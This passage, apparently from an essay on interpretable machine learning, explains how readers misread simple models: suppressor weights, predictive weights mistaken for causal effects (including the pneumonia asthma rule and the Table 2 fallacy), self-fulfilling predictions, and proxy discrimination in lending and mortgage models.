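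A reader can't tell the two towns apart from the formula alone, but could do so with a count of how many people have the disease at each age. This doesn't require causal knowledge, which matters for further questions, such as why age and the disease are related, or what would happen if a patient took blood pressure pills. A hospital could therefore prevent the simplest misreading by printing each feature's own relation to the outcome next to its weight.

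Defenders of simple models can object that nothing is wrong with the weights. The −0.5 accurately describes how the model uses age, and Rudin never promised that a model's explanation would describe the world. The weight even reflects a fact about patients, because among those with the same blood pressure, the older ones are less likely to be ill. A reader who always adds "if the other features stay the same" will not be misled.

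This is a good defense for someone who wants to check one calculation. If a clerk types 80 instead of 40, the weight correctly shows that the score will be 20 points too low. But the weight can mislead people about the model as well as about the world. Most readers would expect a model with a negative weight on age to give older people lower scores. This one gives a healthy person 100 points at both 40 and 80, because the rise in blood pressure exactly offsets the deduction for age. The score is therefore unrelated to age. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing how each input influences a model can be useful, for instance when looking for bugs. They argue that this isn't enough, because real inputs change together and an analyst who varies one at a time creates cases that seldom occur.

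It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Wilming and colleagues believe people normally assume a highlighted feature is related to the outcome, but they did not test this on readers. They also say the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Activation patterns

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors want any measure of importance to have what they call the statistical association property:

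if the measure marks feature j as important, then xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

Model weights lack this property, and so do many popular post-hoc explanations. Haufe and colleagues proposed a way to convert the weights of a linear model into numbers that have it, at least when the model has separated the signal from the noise well. They call these numbers an activation pattern. For a model with one output ŷ, the entry for feature j is

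aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

A model's pattern measures how closely each feature moves with the model's score across real cases. In the blood pressure example, age has a weight of −0.5 but a pattern value of 0, because the score has no relation to age. Blood pressure has a weight of 1 and a pattern value of 1, because people who are ill have scores and blood pressure 20 points higher than healthy people of the same age. In the simulation with 64 sensors, the patterns from all three models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true map.

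Haufe and colleagues prove that for ordinary linear regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the outcome, taken one feature at a time. This makes the remedy awkward for people who want to learn from a linear model, because they could have calculated these covariances without fitting one. In the simulation, the covariances did about as well as the patterns.

Activation patterns can mislead too, because they describe each feature separately. In the flu example, the pattern for vaccination would be positive, and a reader interested in the vaccine would learn more from its negative weight in the model that includes age. Since the weight and the pattern can each mislead where the other doesn't, anyone who publishes a linear model should give both for each feature and explain the difference. The patterns also shouldn't be used to decide which features to delete,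 because removing age from the blood pressure model would ruin its predictions.

Patterns also depend on how well the model works, because they will include any noise left in its output. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports only the size of each pattern entry, because the sign can still depend on how the researchers labeled the classes, on the model's penalty and on correlations between brain regions.

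### Extensions to curves and interactions

Clark and colleagues extended the idea to GAMs with a method called PatternGAM. It rescales each curve in the fitted model according to how well that curve predicts the outcome on its own. The curve for age in the blood pressure example would become flat. Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular explanation methods and over the usual reading of GAM curves on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which the researchers know which pixels matter.

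Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) present PatternLocal, a method for more complex models, in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It uses an existing method to fit a small linear model around one case, then converts that model's weights into a pattern using training cases similar to that case. They tested it on 2,500 artificial cases whose label depended on two features jointly, with a suppressor as a third feature. Three common methods gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also did consistently better than the other methods on XAI-TRIS. However, PatternLocal needs representative training data with enough cases similar to the one it explains, and these may be hard to find for an unusual patient.

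A harder problem is that some features are informative only in combination. Suppose borrowers earn either dollars or euros, borrow in either currency, and default only when the two differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the currency of the income nor the currency of the loan is related to default by itself. A measure computed one feature at a time gives both a score of zero, although together they determine the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make this criticism of activation patterns and their successors, which they regard as ways of refitting one feature at a time. Clark and colleagues do have a procedure for pairs of features that a GAM includes explicitly.

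Martin and Haufe's own method modifies Shapley values, which average how much a prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, over all combinations of the other features. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes adds 40 to the reading, and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. With the rates and noise they assume, a reading of 130 implies about a 21% chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate, but a 99% chance after 20 grams. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective. The modified version uses a causal diagram to credit the adjustment for breakfast to glucose, and gives breakfast zero. It can still credit features that matter only in combination.

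The drawback is that someone has to supply the diagram, which Martin and Haufe note often takes expert knowledge. They add that their method is currently too slow when there are many features. In the breakfast example, anyone who can draw the diagram already knows that breakfast doesn't prevent diabetes. The diagram was more useful for eight proteins whose causal links biologists had already mapped. One of them had a slight positive association with the target. Its ordinary values were mixed or even negative, but its modified values were positive.

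## Mistaking predictive weights for causal effects

A feature can have a stable weight, appear in every good model and be related to the outcome on its own, and a reader can still go wrong by acting on it. Suppose a lender finds that borrowers who have taken free debt advice default more often than the rest. Its formula, which uses no other features, adds 9 percentage points to their predicted risk. Someone who reads that line might want to know any of these things:

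- how the prediction changes if a clerk changes this entry
- how borrowers who took advice compare with those who didn't
- what would happen to defaults if the lender sent more people for advice

The +9 correctly describes the prediction and, because the formula has only one feature, it also describes the difference between the two groups. (In the flu example, those two answers had opposite signs once the model included age: −5 and +3.4 points.) But the effect of sending people for advice depends on why the groups differ. Suppose the causes run like this, with each arrow pointing from a cause to its effect:

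job loss → debt advice

job loss → default

debt advice → default

People who lose their jobs are more likely to seek advice and also more likely to default, while advice makes default less likely. The lender doesn't record job losses. If it did, the figures for 2,000 borrowers would look like this:

| Defaults | Took advice | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Lost their job | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
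| Kept their job | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

Half of the borrowers lost their jobs. If everyone took advice, the default rate would be (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5%, and if nobody did, it would be (40 + 10)/2 = 25%. The effect of advice is therefore −7.5 points, provided job loss is the only thing that influences both advice and default. A manager who mistook the +9 for the effect of advice and closed the advice service would raise the default rate from 20.5% to 25%.

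### The asthma rule

A well-known example is a 1990s project that looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and patients with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained a rule-based system on hospital records. One of their rule sets marked 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk, and only 15 of those (1%) died. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the same records, including rules, logistic regression and a neural network.

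All the patients in those records had been in hospital, so the models could only predict who would die *in hospital*. Cooper and colleagues explained that to use the models for decisions about home treatment, doctors had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues made the same point, so they named their two groups "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "outpatient" and "admit".

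The assumption was apparently false for patients with asthma. The two papers list asthma among the features but don't report a rule about it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author, the computer scientist Rich Caruana, had been on the original team, reports that the rule-based system produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The rule was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk.

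Some made-up death rates show what the rule could do in the hands of a triage nurse, who decides which patients need a bed:

| | Usual hospital care | Sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 25% |
| No asthma | 11% | 13% |

The model's training data include only the column for usual hospital care. A nurse who sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk will start with those who have asthma, and their death rate will rise from 5% to 25%. The nurse has mistaken the low death rate of asthma patients who received intensive care for a measure of how dangerous asthma is.

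Caruana and colleagues give no figures on treatment to support their explanation, and other explanations would produce the same rule. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Doctors may also admit people with asthma when their pneumonia is still mild. If so, these patients were less ill than the others from the start, and it might be safe to send some of them home. The nurse would need to know which explanation is right but could not tell from the rule.

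### What the team did about it

The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network ranked the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression. On the other dataset, the gap was only about two points. The team still decided the networks were too risky to try on patients, reasoning that if the rule-based system had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too.

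The team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing that feature or retraining the network without asthma patients. But they worried that they had no way to see what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

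Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM, with extra terms for some pairs of features, to the 14,199 patients in the older records. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (86% against 84% on the same measure), and its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did its graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating this before anyone used the model. The team had not known about the patterns for chest pain and heart disease because the rule-based system of the 1990s had no rules about them, Caruana explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary published by the scientific society AAAS.

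### Two lessons from the same case

Caruana and colleagues take the case as an argument for readable models. Someone read the dangerous rule, and the team kept it away from patients. A network with the same flaw would have performed very well on every test, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. The case is probably the strongest practical example in support of Rudin's claim that people need to be able to catch a model's mistakes.

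The case also shows how little a reader learns from a rule alone. The team recognized the problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. A reader without that knowledge would have drawn a false conclusion about asthma from a rule that accurately described the records. The team's medical knowledge protected the patients, and they had a chance to apply it because the rule was readable.

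Readers are also much less likely to question a pattern they expected. In the GAM, patients had a lower predicted risk if their record contained no abnormal result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. Few readers would be surprised by this, but a hospital would not make patients safer by no longer ordering the test. Cancer raised the predicted risk, and few readers would question that either. But part of the increase could reflect how doctors treat pneumonia in people who are already dying.

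A bad rule can also go unnoticed in a long list. The rule sets in the study by Cooper and colleagues contained between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204. Someone had to find a single rule about asthma in a list like that.

Whether the asthma weight counts as a mistake depends on what the model is for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a set of slides from 2022, Caruana calls the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get, while doctors deciding whether to give that care need to know what would happen without it.

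### The Table 2 fallacy

Adding the right features to a model can correct a misleading weight. In the debt advice example, adding job loss to the formula changes the weight on advice from +9 to −7.5, its true effect. But the features that make one weight causal can distort the others, as *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains. The name comes from the usual layout of medical papers, where the first table describes the participants and the second lists an adjusted estimate for every variable in the model.

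Their example is a study of whether infection with HIV raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. Age and smoking may affect both infection and stroke, so the researchers include them:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

They assume that age affects smoking, HIV and stroke, that smoking affects HIV and stroke, and that HIV affects stroke. If nothing else matters, β₁, the weight on HIV, is the whole effect of HIV. But β₂, the weight on smoking, is only part of the effect of smoking. Smoking does some of its harm by making HIV infection more likely, and the model removes that part by comparing smokers and nonsmokers with the same HIV status. The weight on age leaves out any effect age has through smoking and HIV. The table prints all three numbers in one column, and most readers will take each as a whole effect.

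A variable's weight can leave out its entire causal effect if that effect passes through another variable in the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a missed payment raises the risk of default, and includes debt advice in the model because it affects both. A missed payment raises the risk by 30 percentage points. Advice cuts the chance of a missed payment by 20 points and helps in no other way. Advice therefore lowers the risk of default by 0.20 × 30 = 6 points, but its weight in this model is zero, because it makes no difference among people with the same payment record. The model gives the correct effect of a missed payment, but anyone who reads the weight on advice as its effect will wrongly conclude that advice is useless.

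Unrecorded causes can make the other weights even more misleading. Suppose chronic stress makes people more likely to smoke and to have a stroke, but doesn't affect HIV infection except through smoking. Then β₁ is still the correct effect of HIV, because people with the same age and smoking habits are comparable in every way that matters for estimating that effect. But β₂ mixes the effect of smoking with that of stress.

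The weight on age also misstates its effect on stroke risk. If older people are more likely to smoke, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to have another reason to smoke, such as stress. Among people with the same smoking habits, the younger ones will therefore tend to be more stressed, which raises their risk of stroke and makes age look less important than it is. The researchers can't fix this by leaving smoking out of the model, because then the estimated effect of HIV would be wrong.

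Westreich and Greenland describe another way to misread a model, which arises when one variable's effect depends on another. If the effect of HIV changes with age, the weight printed next to HIV gives its effect only for people whose age is zero. Researchers can choose a more sensible zero by recording age as years above or below 40, but a reader who doesn't notice which zero they chose will still misread the weight.

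They propose fitting a separate model for each effect of interest and labeling every estimate as a total or a partial effect. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise advises that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and recommends against reporting the other weights. That makes sense for a study of one effect, but the user of a scorecard needs every weight to calculate the score.

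Researchers built the models discussed above specifically to estimate an effect. People who build a scorecard choose features for their predictive power, without asking which features cause which. If a careful causal model gives only one weight that readers can safely treat as a total effect, they have no reason to expect even one from a scorecard.

### How often people make the mistake

Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, checked how often medical researchers mix up the aims of predicting an outcome and finding its causes. They took 180 studies of patients from leading journals in six fields, starting with the January 2018 issues, and examined whether each study's question, methods, results and conclusions all fitted the same aim. In 46 of the studies (26%), they did not.

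Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 (30%) interpreted the predictors as causes. These studies often listed the predictors that patients could change and suggested that patients change them to improve their prospects. One study that presented a risk score for dementia concluded that a higher body mass index had some protective effects. Conversely, 25 of the 127 studies that aimed to find causes chose the variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome, without considering what causes what.

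These counts are somewhat uncertain. One researcher classified most of the studies alone and consulted a second on 15 of them. The classification also depends on how researchers described their work, and Ramspek and colleagues accept that not every study that conflates prediction and causality reaches a wrong conclusion. But they chose prominent journals, where they expected the problem to be less common. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* later found it in 80% of 40 articles on treating people with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis, and suggests that the earlier review may have found a lower rate because it focused on top-ranked journals.

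Readers also mistake predictive weights for causal effects. Ramspek and colleagues describe a survey by Zalpuri and co-workers of 435 people at an international conference on blood transfusion. The survey asked them how to interpret a logistic regression whose variables a program had selected step by step for prediction. Sixty percent agreed with a causal interpretation, and 40% thought that selecting variables this way was a valid method of adjusting for other causes. These attendees presumably read medical research more often than most loan applicants do. The survey measured agreement with statements about a model, so it can't show how many would have changed a patient's treatment as a result.

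Papers on new readable models sometimes encourage readers to treat predictive weights as causal effects. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) present a method that gives each case its own linear formula. They write in the abstract that feature contributions can help to identify biomarkers or risk genes. The suggestion about biomarkers is fairly modest, because a biomarker only has to be associated with a disease. But many readers will understand a "risk gene" as one that helps to cause the disease, and weights fitted for prediction can't establish that.

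### Reasons for refusal read as advice

Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. With a scorecard, the lender can copy these reasons from the lines where the applicant lost points. Ana's letter would list a late payment and card balances above 80% of her limit. She would naturally read the second reason as advice to lower that percentage.

Ana can lower her debt ratio in several ways, which all earn the same points on the scorecard. If she pays $400 off her cards from her wages, she may well become a safer borrower. Borrowing the money from her brother would leave her total debt the same, and so would asking the card company for a higher limit. If her limit rose from $5,000 to $5,500, her $4,300 debt would be 78% of the limit, so she would drop to 2 points and get the loan. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking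 for more credit while spending the same. The credit-scoring companies FICO and Experian publish guides to improving a score, although such strategies don't fundamentally change anyone's ability to repay.

The letter also leaves out steps that would help Ana but aren't on the card. Taking debt advice or finding a steadier job might do more to prevent a default than anything that would improve her score.

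If many applicants follow the advice, the card becomes less reliable. Suppose 6% of people with low balances default, compared with 14% of people with high balances. If 250 people with high balances get higher limits and join 1,000 people with low balances, the low-balance group's default rate rises to (60 + 35)/1,250 = 7.6%. A low balance is now weaker evidence of a safe borrower, even though nobody has lied and the card hasn't changed.

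Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to offer recommendations of this kind as ways of changing the real outcome. An optimal model may use features that are effects of the outcome, as a symptom is an effect of a disease, and treating the symptom won't necessarily cure the disease. Changing a suppressor variable won't help either. But reasons for refusal are still useful to Ana, who needs to know what would get her the loan. A lender's letter could serve her better by separating advice on getting the loan from advice on avoiding default. The scorecard shows what would change the lender's decision, but the lender needs other evidence to say what would make her less likely to default.

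Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. It gave one patient a probability of about 93%, and the six features that raised it most were all drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. The researchers stress that the model isn't causal. Patients on high doses probably have cancer that isn't responding well, so a manager who cut the doses to improve the hospital's readmission figures could do them a great deal of harm.

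### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also harm people by changing what happens to them after the prediction. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this can happen even with accurate models, once doctors use them to decide on treatment. A card with one line is enough to see how. Suppose a hospital has always treated every patient with a certain cancer, and that two-year survival would be as follows:

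| | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumor | 30% | 10% |
| Slow-growing tumor | 70% | 65% |

The hospital's records contain only treated patients, so its card correctly gives their chance of survival as 30% for a fast-growing tumor and 70% for a slow-growing one. The doctors then decide to spare patients a hard treatment if their chance of survival is below 50%. They stop treating people with fast-growing tumors, who benefited most from the treatment, and as a result 20 more of every 100 such patients die within two years.

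The card looks better in the new records because the gap in survival between the two groups has grown from 40 points to 60. A careful analyst would notice that only 10% of patients with fast-growing tumors survive, when the card predicted 30%. But if the analyst decides that these patients must be sicker than anyone thought and changes the card to 10%, its predictions will match the outcomes exactly, and nothing in the hospital's own figures will show that the treatment used to work.

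The asthma rule would have failed more visibly. Patients with a low predicted risk would have gone home and died, and the records would have shown that the predictions were wrong. Lipton cites the case as an example of a model whose use in triage would invalidate its own predictions. A harmful prediction is harder to detect when acting on it makes it come true, because the records then appear to support the model.

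Lenders can run into the same problem if they charge higher interest to applicants who seem likely to default. Higher payments are harder to keep up, so some of these borrowers will default because of the higher rate, and the lender will count those defaults as correct predictions.

### What it takes to avoid the mistake

One response is to build a model that answers the causal question. Ramspek and colleagues describe counterfactual prediction, which estimates a person's risk under each available treatment, including those the person didn't receive. Such a model would give the triage nurse two risk estimates for each patient, one for hospital and one for home. Studies of this kind are still rare, and Ramspek and colleagues came across none in their review.

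Unlike an ordinary scorecard, the method requires the analyst to draw a diagram of what causes what, and it needs records of the treatment and of everything important that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If a lender never records job losses, no calculation can recover the −7.5 points for debt advice. The method also needs comparable people who received each treatment. If doctors sent every patient with asthma to hospital, the data can't show what happens to such patients at home.

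Cooper and colleagues recognized this difficulty. The ideal data would come from a trial that sent pneumonia patients home at random, but they considered such a trial unethical because some of those patients would be severely ill. They suggested randomly giving some doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. That would be a good test of whether using the model helps, but it wouldn't justify reading the model's weights as causal effects.

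Some of the same researchers later used data on 2,287 patients, including people treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) found that a neural network predicted best, and they estimated how using it would affect costs and quality of care. But doctors had still chosen whom to send home, so a prediction from facts known before admission describes the risk under whatever care the doctors then chose.

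Having an expert edit the model takes less work. In the GAM for pneumonia, a doctor can delete the graph for asthma or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall. This is an advantage over a neural network. But somebody has to notice the problem first, which is feasible with the 56 terms of the pneumonia model and much harder with the more than 4,000 terms of the readmission model.

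The editor also has to know what the correct graph looks like, which the records don't show. If the editor deletes the asthma graph, the model adds no risk for asthma, although Caruana and colleagues believe that without hospital care these patients' risk is much higher. Related features, such as wheezing, may also carry part of the same misleading pattern. And because asthma was associated with a lower death rate in the old records, the corrected model will probably score slightly worse on them than the dangerous one, so a hospital that chooses models by test accuracy alone would go back to the dangerous one.

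The simplest response is to warn the reader. Caruana and colleagues include a section explaining why their graphs show correlation and not causation. Ramspek and colleagues recommend keeping the term "risk factor" for causes and calling everything else a "predictor". Both take little effort, but readers can easily agree with a general warning and then forget it when a particular line seems to make sense.

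A specific warning would probably help more. The pneumonia model could carry a label such as "risk of death for patients admitted to hospital and given the usual care; does not show who can safely go home". To write it, the developers need to know how patients came to be in their records and what care they received. The nurse then knows not to send someone home because of the asthma line, but still has to find out elsewhere how dangerous going home would be.

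## How permitted features carry protected information

Readers also draw conclusions from lines that are missing from a scorecard. The loan card has no line for race, sex or national origin, and many people will infer that it treats all groups neutrally. American law encourages this inference. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to consider race, religion and several other characteristics when they set credit terms. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, quote the regulation that implements it, which bars lenders from taking such characteristics into account "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants".

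Anyone can check in a few seconds whether a three-line scorecard uses a forbidden feature such as race. If it doesn't, two applicants who give the same answers will get the same score, whatever their race. But the answers may differ between groups, and the weights may be larger than if the developer had taken race into account. A permitted feature, or a combination of them, that carries information about a protected characteristic is called a proxy.

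### Leaving a characteristic out of a linear model

Suppose an outcome y really follows this formula:

y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e

Here x is a permitted feature, s is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else, and e is noise. A developer who leaves out s and fits y to x alone will get a weight of Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Replacing y with the true formula, and dropping the noise because it is unrelated to x, gives

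fitted weight on x = b₁ + β × Cov(x, s)/Var(x)

When a model omits the protected feature, the permitted feature gets its own weight plus the protected feature's weight times the strength of the link between the two. Statisticians call the added amount omitted variable bias. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, points out that this bias doesn't shrink as the data grow. It is zero only if the protected feature's weight is zero or the two features are unrelated.

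When x is a yes-or-no feature, the strength of the link is easy to calculate. It is the share of protected people among those who have the feature, minus their share among those who don't. The loan card gives a point to anyone who has lived at the same address for under two years. Suppose 10,000 past borrowers include 1,400 recent migrants, meaning people who arrived in the past five years:

| Defaults | Recent migrants | Everyone else |
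|---|---|---|
| Under two years at the address | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| Two years or more | 56 of 400 (14%) | 456 of 7,600 (6%) |

A short stay adds 1 percentage point to the risk of default. Being a recent migrant adds 8, perhaps because new arrivals more often have temporary jobs. Recent migrants make up 50% of the borrowers with a short stay and 5% of the rest, a difference of 0.45. If the lender leaves out migration, the weight on a short stay rises from 1 point to 1 + 8 × 0.45 = 4.6 points.

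Suppose the lender turns risks into a score by giving one point for every 4 percentage points of risk, rounded to the nearest whole number. If the model included migration, a short stay at an address would earn no points. The scorecard has a line about addresses only because it has no line about migration. The address line applies to 71% of recent migrants and 12% of everyone else. It also overstates the risk of people who were born in the country and have just moved. The model gives them an 11% risk of default, but only 7% of them default.

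Leaving migration out of the formula still helps migrants. Including it would make their average predicted risk 8.6 points higher than other people's. Without it, the gap is 2.8 points, but only 0.6 points of that comes from the real difference between short and long stays.

In Žliobaitė's example, people in an imaginary society earn 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, and immigrants earn 500 less than natives with the same education. A regression that ignores ethnicity, fitted to ten people, gives a salary of 602 plus 128 per year of education. The immigrants in the data have less education on average, so the higher weight on education puts them further behind natives. Žliobaitė concludes that removing the sensitive feature is likely to amplify discrimination. That is true compared with a formula that pays everyone 100 per year of education, which would leave an average gap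 of 260 between the groups, while the regression leaves about 333. But both gaps are far below the 760 in the original salaries.

These calculations suggest that an auditor can test for proxies by fitting the model with and without the protected characteristic and checking whether a suspect feature's weight changes. The weight on a short stay, for example, rises from 1 to 4.6. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) warns that this test works poorly with ridge regression and the lasso. Each method divides weight between overlapping features in its own way, so a changed weight may reflect only the fitting method. This limits the test's use on simple models, because the lasso produces many of the short models meant for people to read.

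### Obvious proxies, weak proxies and biased outcomes

The best-known proxy is a postcode. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) cites Amazon's free same-day delivery, which excluded predominantly Black neighborhoods even though race was not a criterion. Someone who reads a short formula can spot a postcode and object to it, but other features are harder to judge. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that people also call income and prior arrests proxies for race, and that the definition of a racial proxy is "far from obvious". Income is related to race in many places, but it also helps show whether someone can afford a loan. A lender that removed every feature related to race might have few left.

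Many features that each reveal little can also identify a group when combined. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other have some feature, such as a store card. Guessing people's group from this feature would be right 60% of the time. With 21 such features, unrelated to each other within each group, guessing the group that most of them point to would be right about 83% of the time, and with 51 it would be right about 93% of the time. Real features overlap, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, an auditor who checked the features one at a time might approve all 51. Very small models, such as a three-line scorecard, have an advantage here because they leave much less room for this problem.

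A model can also be unfair because of the outcome its developers chose to predict. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show who was arrested. Suppose 20% of the people released in each of two districts commit another crime, and police arrest half the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%, so a model trained on arrests will rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous. If most of a city's minority residents live in the first district, they will get higher scores for the same behavior. Removing the district from the model may not help much, because people there will also have more prior arrests.

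*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) works out the error that a proxy outcome causes in linear regression and likens it to omitted variable bias. Testing the model on more records won't reveal this error, because those records use the same proxy. The three-rule CORELS list explicitly predicts arrest within two years. A judge who reads it as a prediction of crime is assuming that police arrests accurately reflect crime, and nothing on the list supports that assumption.

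### Simulated mortgages in Boston

Gillis, a legal scholar, and Spiess, who co-wrote the study of house prices, examined how much a lender achieves by removing features. They started with 1990 records of mortgage applications from the Boston area, which show which applications succeeded but not who later defaulted. They therefore simulated the defaults, matching the overall rate to published figures. They assumed that race has no direct effect on default, so applicants who differ only in race have the same risk. They trained their models on 2,000 simulated applicants with about 50 variables each, then applied them to 2,000 new applicants.

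Gillis and Spiess first used a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is far too large to read. They trained it three times and compared its predictions for white, Black and Hispanic applicants. When the forest could use race, the three groups had clearly different distributions of predicted risk. When they removed race, much of the difference remained. When they also removed the ten variables most strongly correlated with race, the gaps shrank but did not disappear.

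Gillis and Spiess assumed that β in the formula above was zero, so removing race shifted no weight onto the other features. This partly explains why removing it made so little difference. The gaps came from differences between the groups in characteristics such as education. The forest without the ten variables is more informative because it shows that features with weaker links to race can still produce a gap. Gillis and Spiess also cite a study of real mortgages by Fuster and colleagues, in which excluding race had a limited effect. They warn readers not to treat their own figures as facts about actual lending.

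For the second part, they fitted a readable model, a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, to ten samples from the same population. Each fit selected from more than 80 yes-or-no features. As with the house prices, the selected features varied a great deal between samples. But in the three fits whose predictions they plotted, each racial group's distribution of predicted risk looked much the same from one fit to the next. An auditor who read one formula to find what caused the gap between Black and white applicants could have blamed different features depending on the sample, although the gap had hardly changed.

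American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination claim: disparate treatment, where a lender considers a forbidden characteristic directly, and disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice has a discriminatory effect. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that people who bring a disparate impact claim must identify the policy that causes the disparity. With a formula, the obvious approach is to name one of its features, but the ten fits suggest that the choice of feature would often be arbitrary.

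Gillis and Spiess conclude that the law should test outcomes instead of relying on what goes into a formula or how it looks. They propose a "discrimination stress test", modeled on the tests that check whether banks could survive a financial crisis. A regulator would run a lender's formula on a test set of applicants and compare the results by group before the lender used it on real applicants. Using the same test set for every lender would make the results comparable, and keeping the set secret would stop lenders from tuning their formulas to pass.

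How much a model's predictions differ between racial groups depends heavily on who applies. When Gillis and Spiess applied the same random forest to two parts of the Boston area, the groups had similar predictions in the more rural part and quite different ones in Suffolk County, which is more urban. Readers couldn't learn this from a formula alone, however short.

The regulator also has to decide which applicants to compare. It could compare all Hispanic applicants with all white applicants, or only those with the same income, credit score and time in their job. The more characteristics it holds equal, the less likely it is to find a gap. Gillis and Spiess regard this choice as a question of values for lawmakers and regulators. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a way to search for models that meet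 a lender's business needs with smaller gaps between groups.

### How simplicity can cost equity

In the Boston simulations, reading a formula was a poor way to find a disparity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that making a formula shorter can create one. They imagine a decision-maker who ranks applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D, and they make these assumptions:

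- An applicant's true value f(x) depends on their features x and not on their group.
- Better features are always rarer in group D. If f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D), where μ is the share of the population with those features and that group.
- No two kinds of applicant have the same value by coincidence.
- A simple model sorts applicants into batches by looking at some features and ignoring others. It scores each batch at its true average, and at least one batch contains applicants of different value.

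Decision trees are simple models in this sense, and so are models that use only a few of the available features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a model by its efficiency, the average value of the people it accepts, and its equity, the share of those people from group D. They prove that for every simple model there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both measures however many people are accepted, and strictly better on both for some number of people accepted.

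A small example shows why. Suppose 400 applicants have the same score on a card that ignores savings:

| | Group A | Group D | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 150 | 50 | 95% |
| No savings | 50 | 150 | 75% |

The lender can make only 100 of these loans. These are the average results of four ways to choose:

| Who gets the 100 loans | Loans to group D | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 50 | 85% |
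| Group D savers first, then anyone at random | 71 | 89% |
| Savers only, at random | 25 | 95% |
| Group A only, at random | 0 | 90% |

A lender that uses only the card has to choose at random. Putting group D's savers first improves both measures, as the theorem implies. The card particularly hurts these savers because they have no way to show that they are safer than they look.

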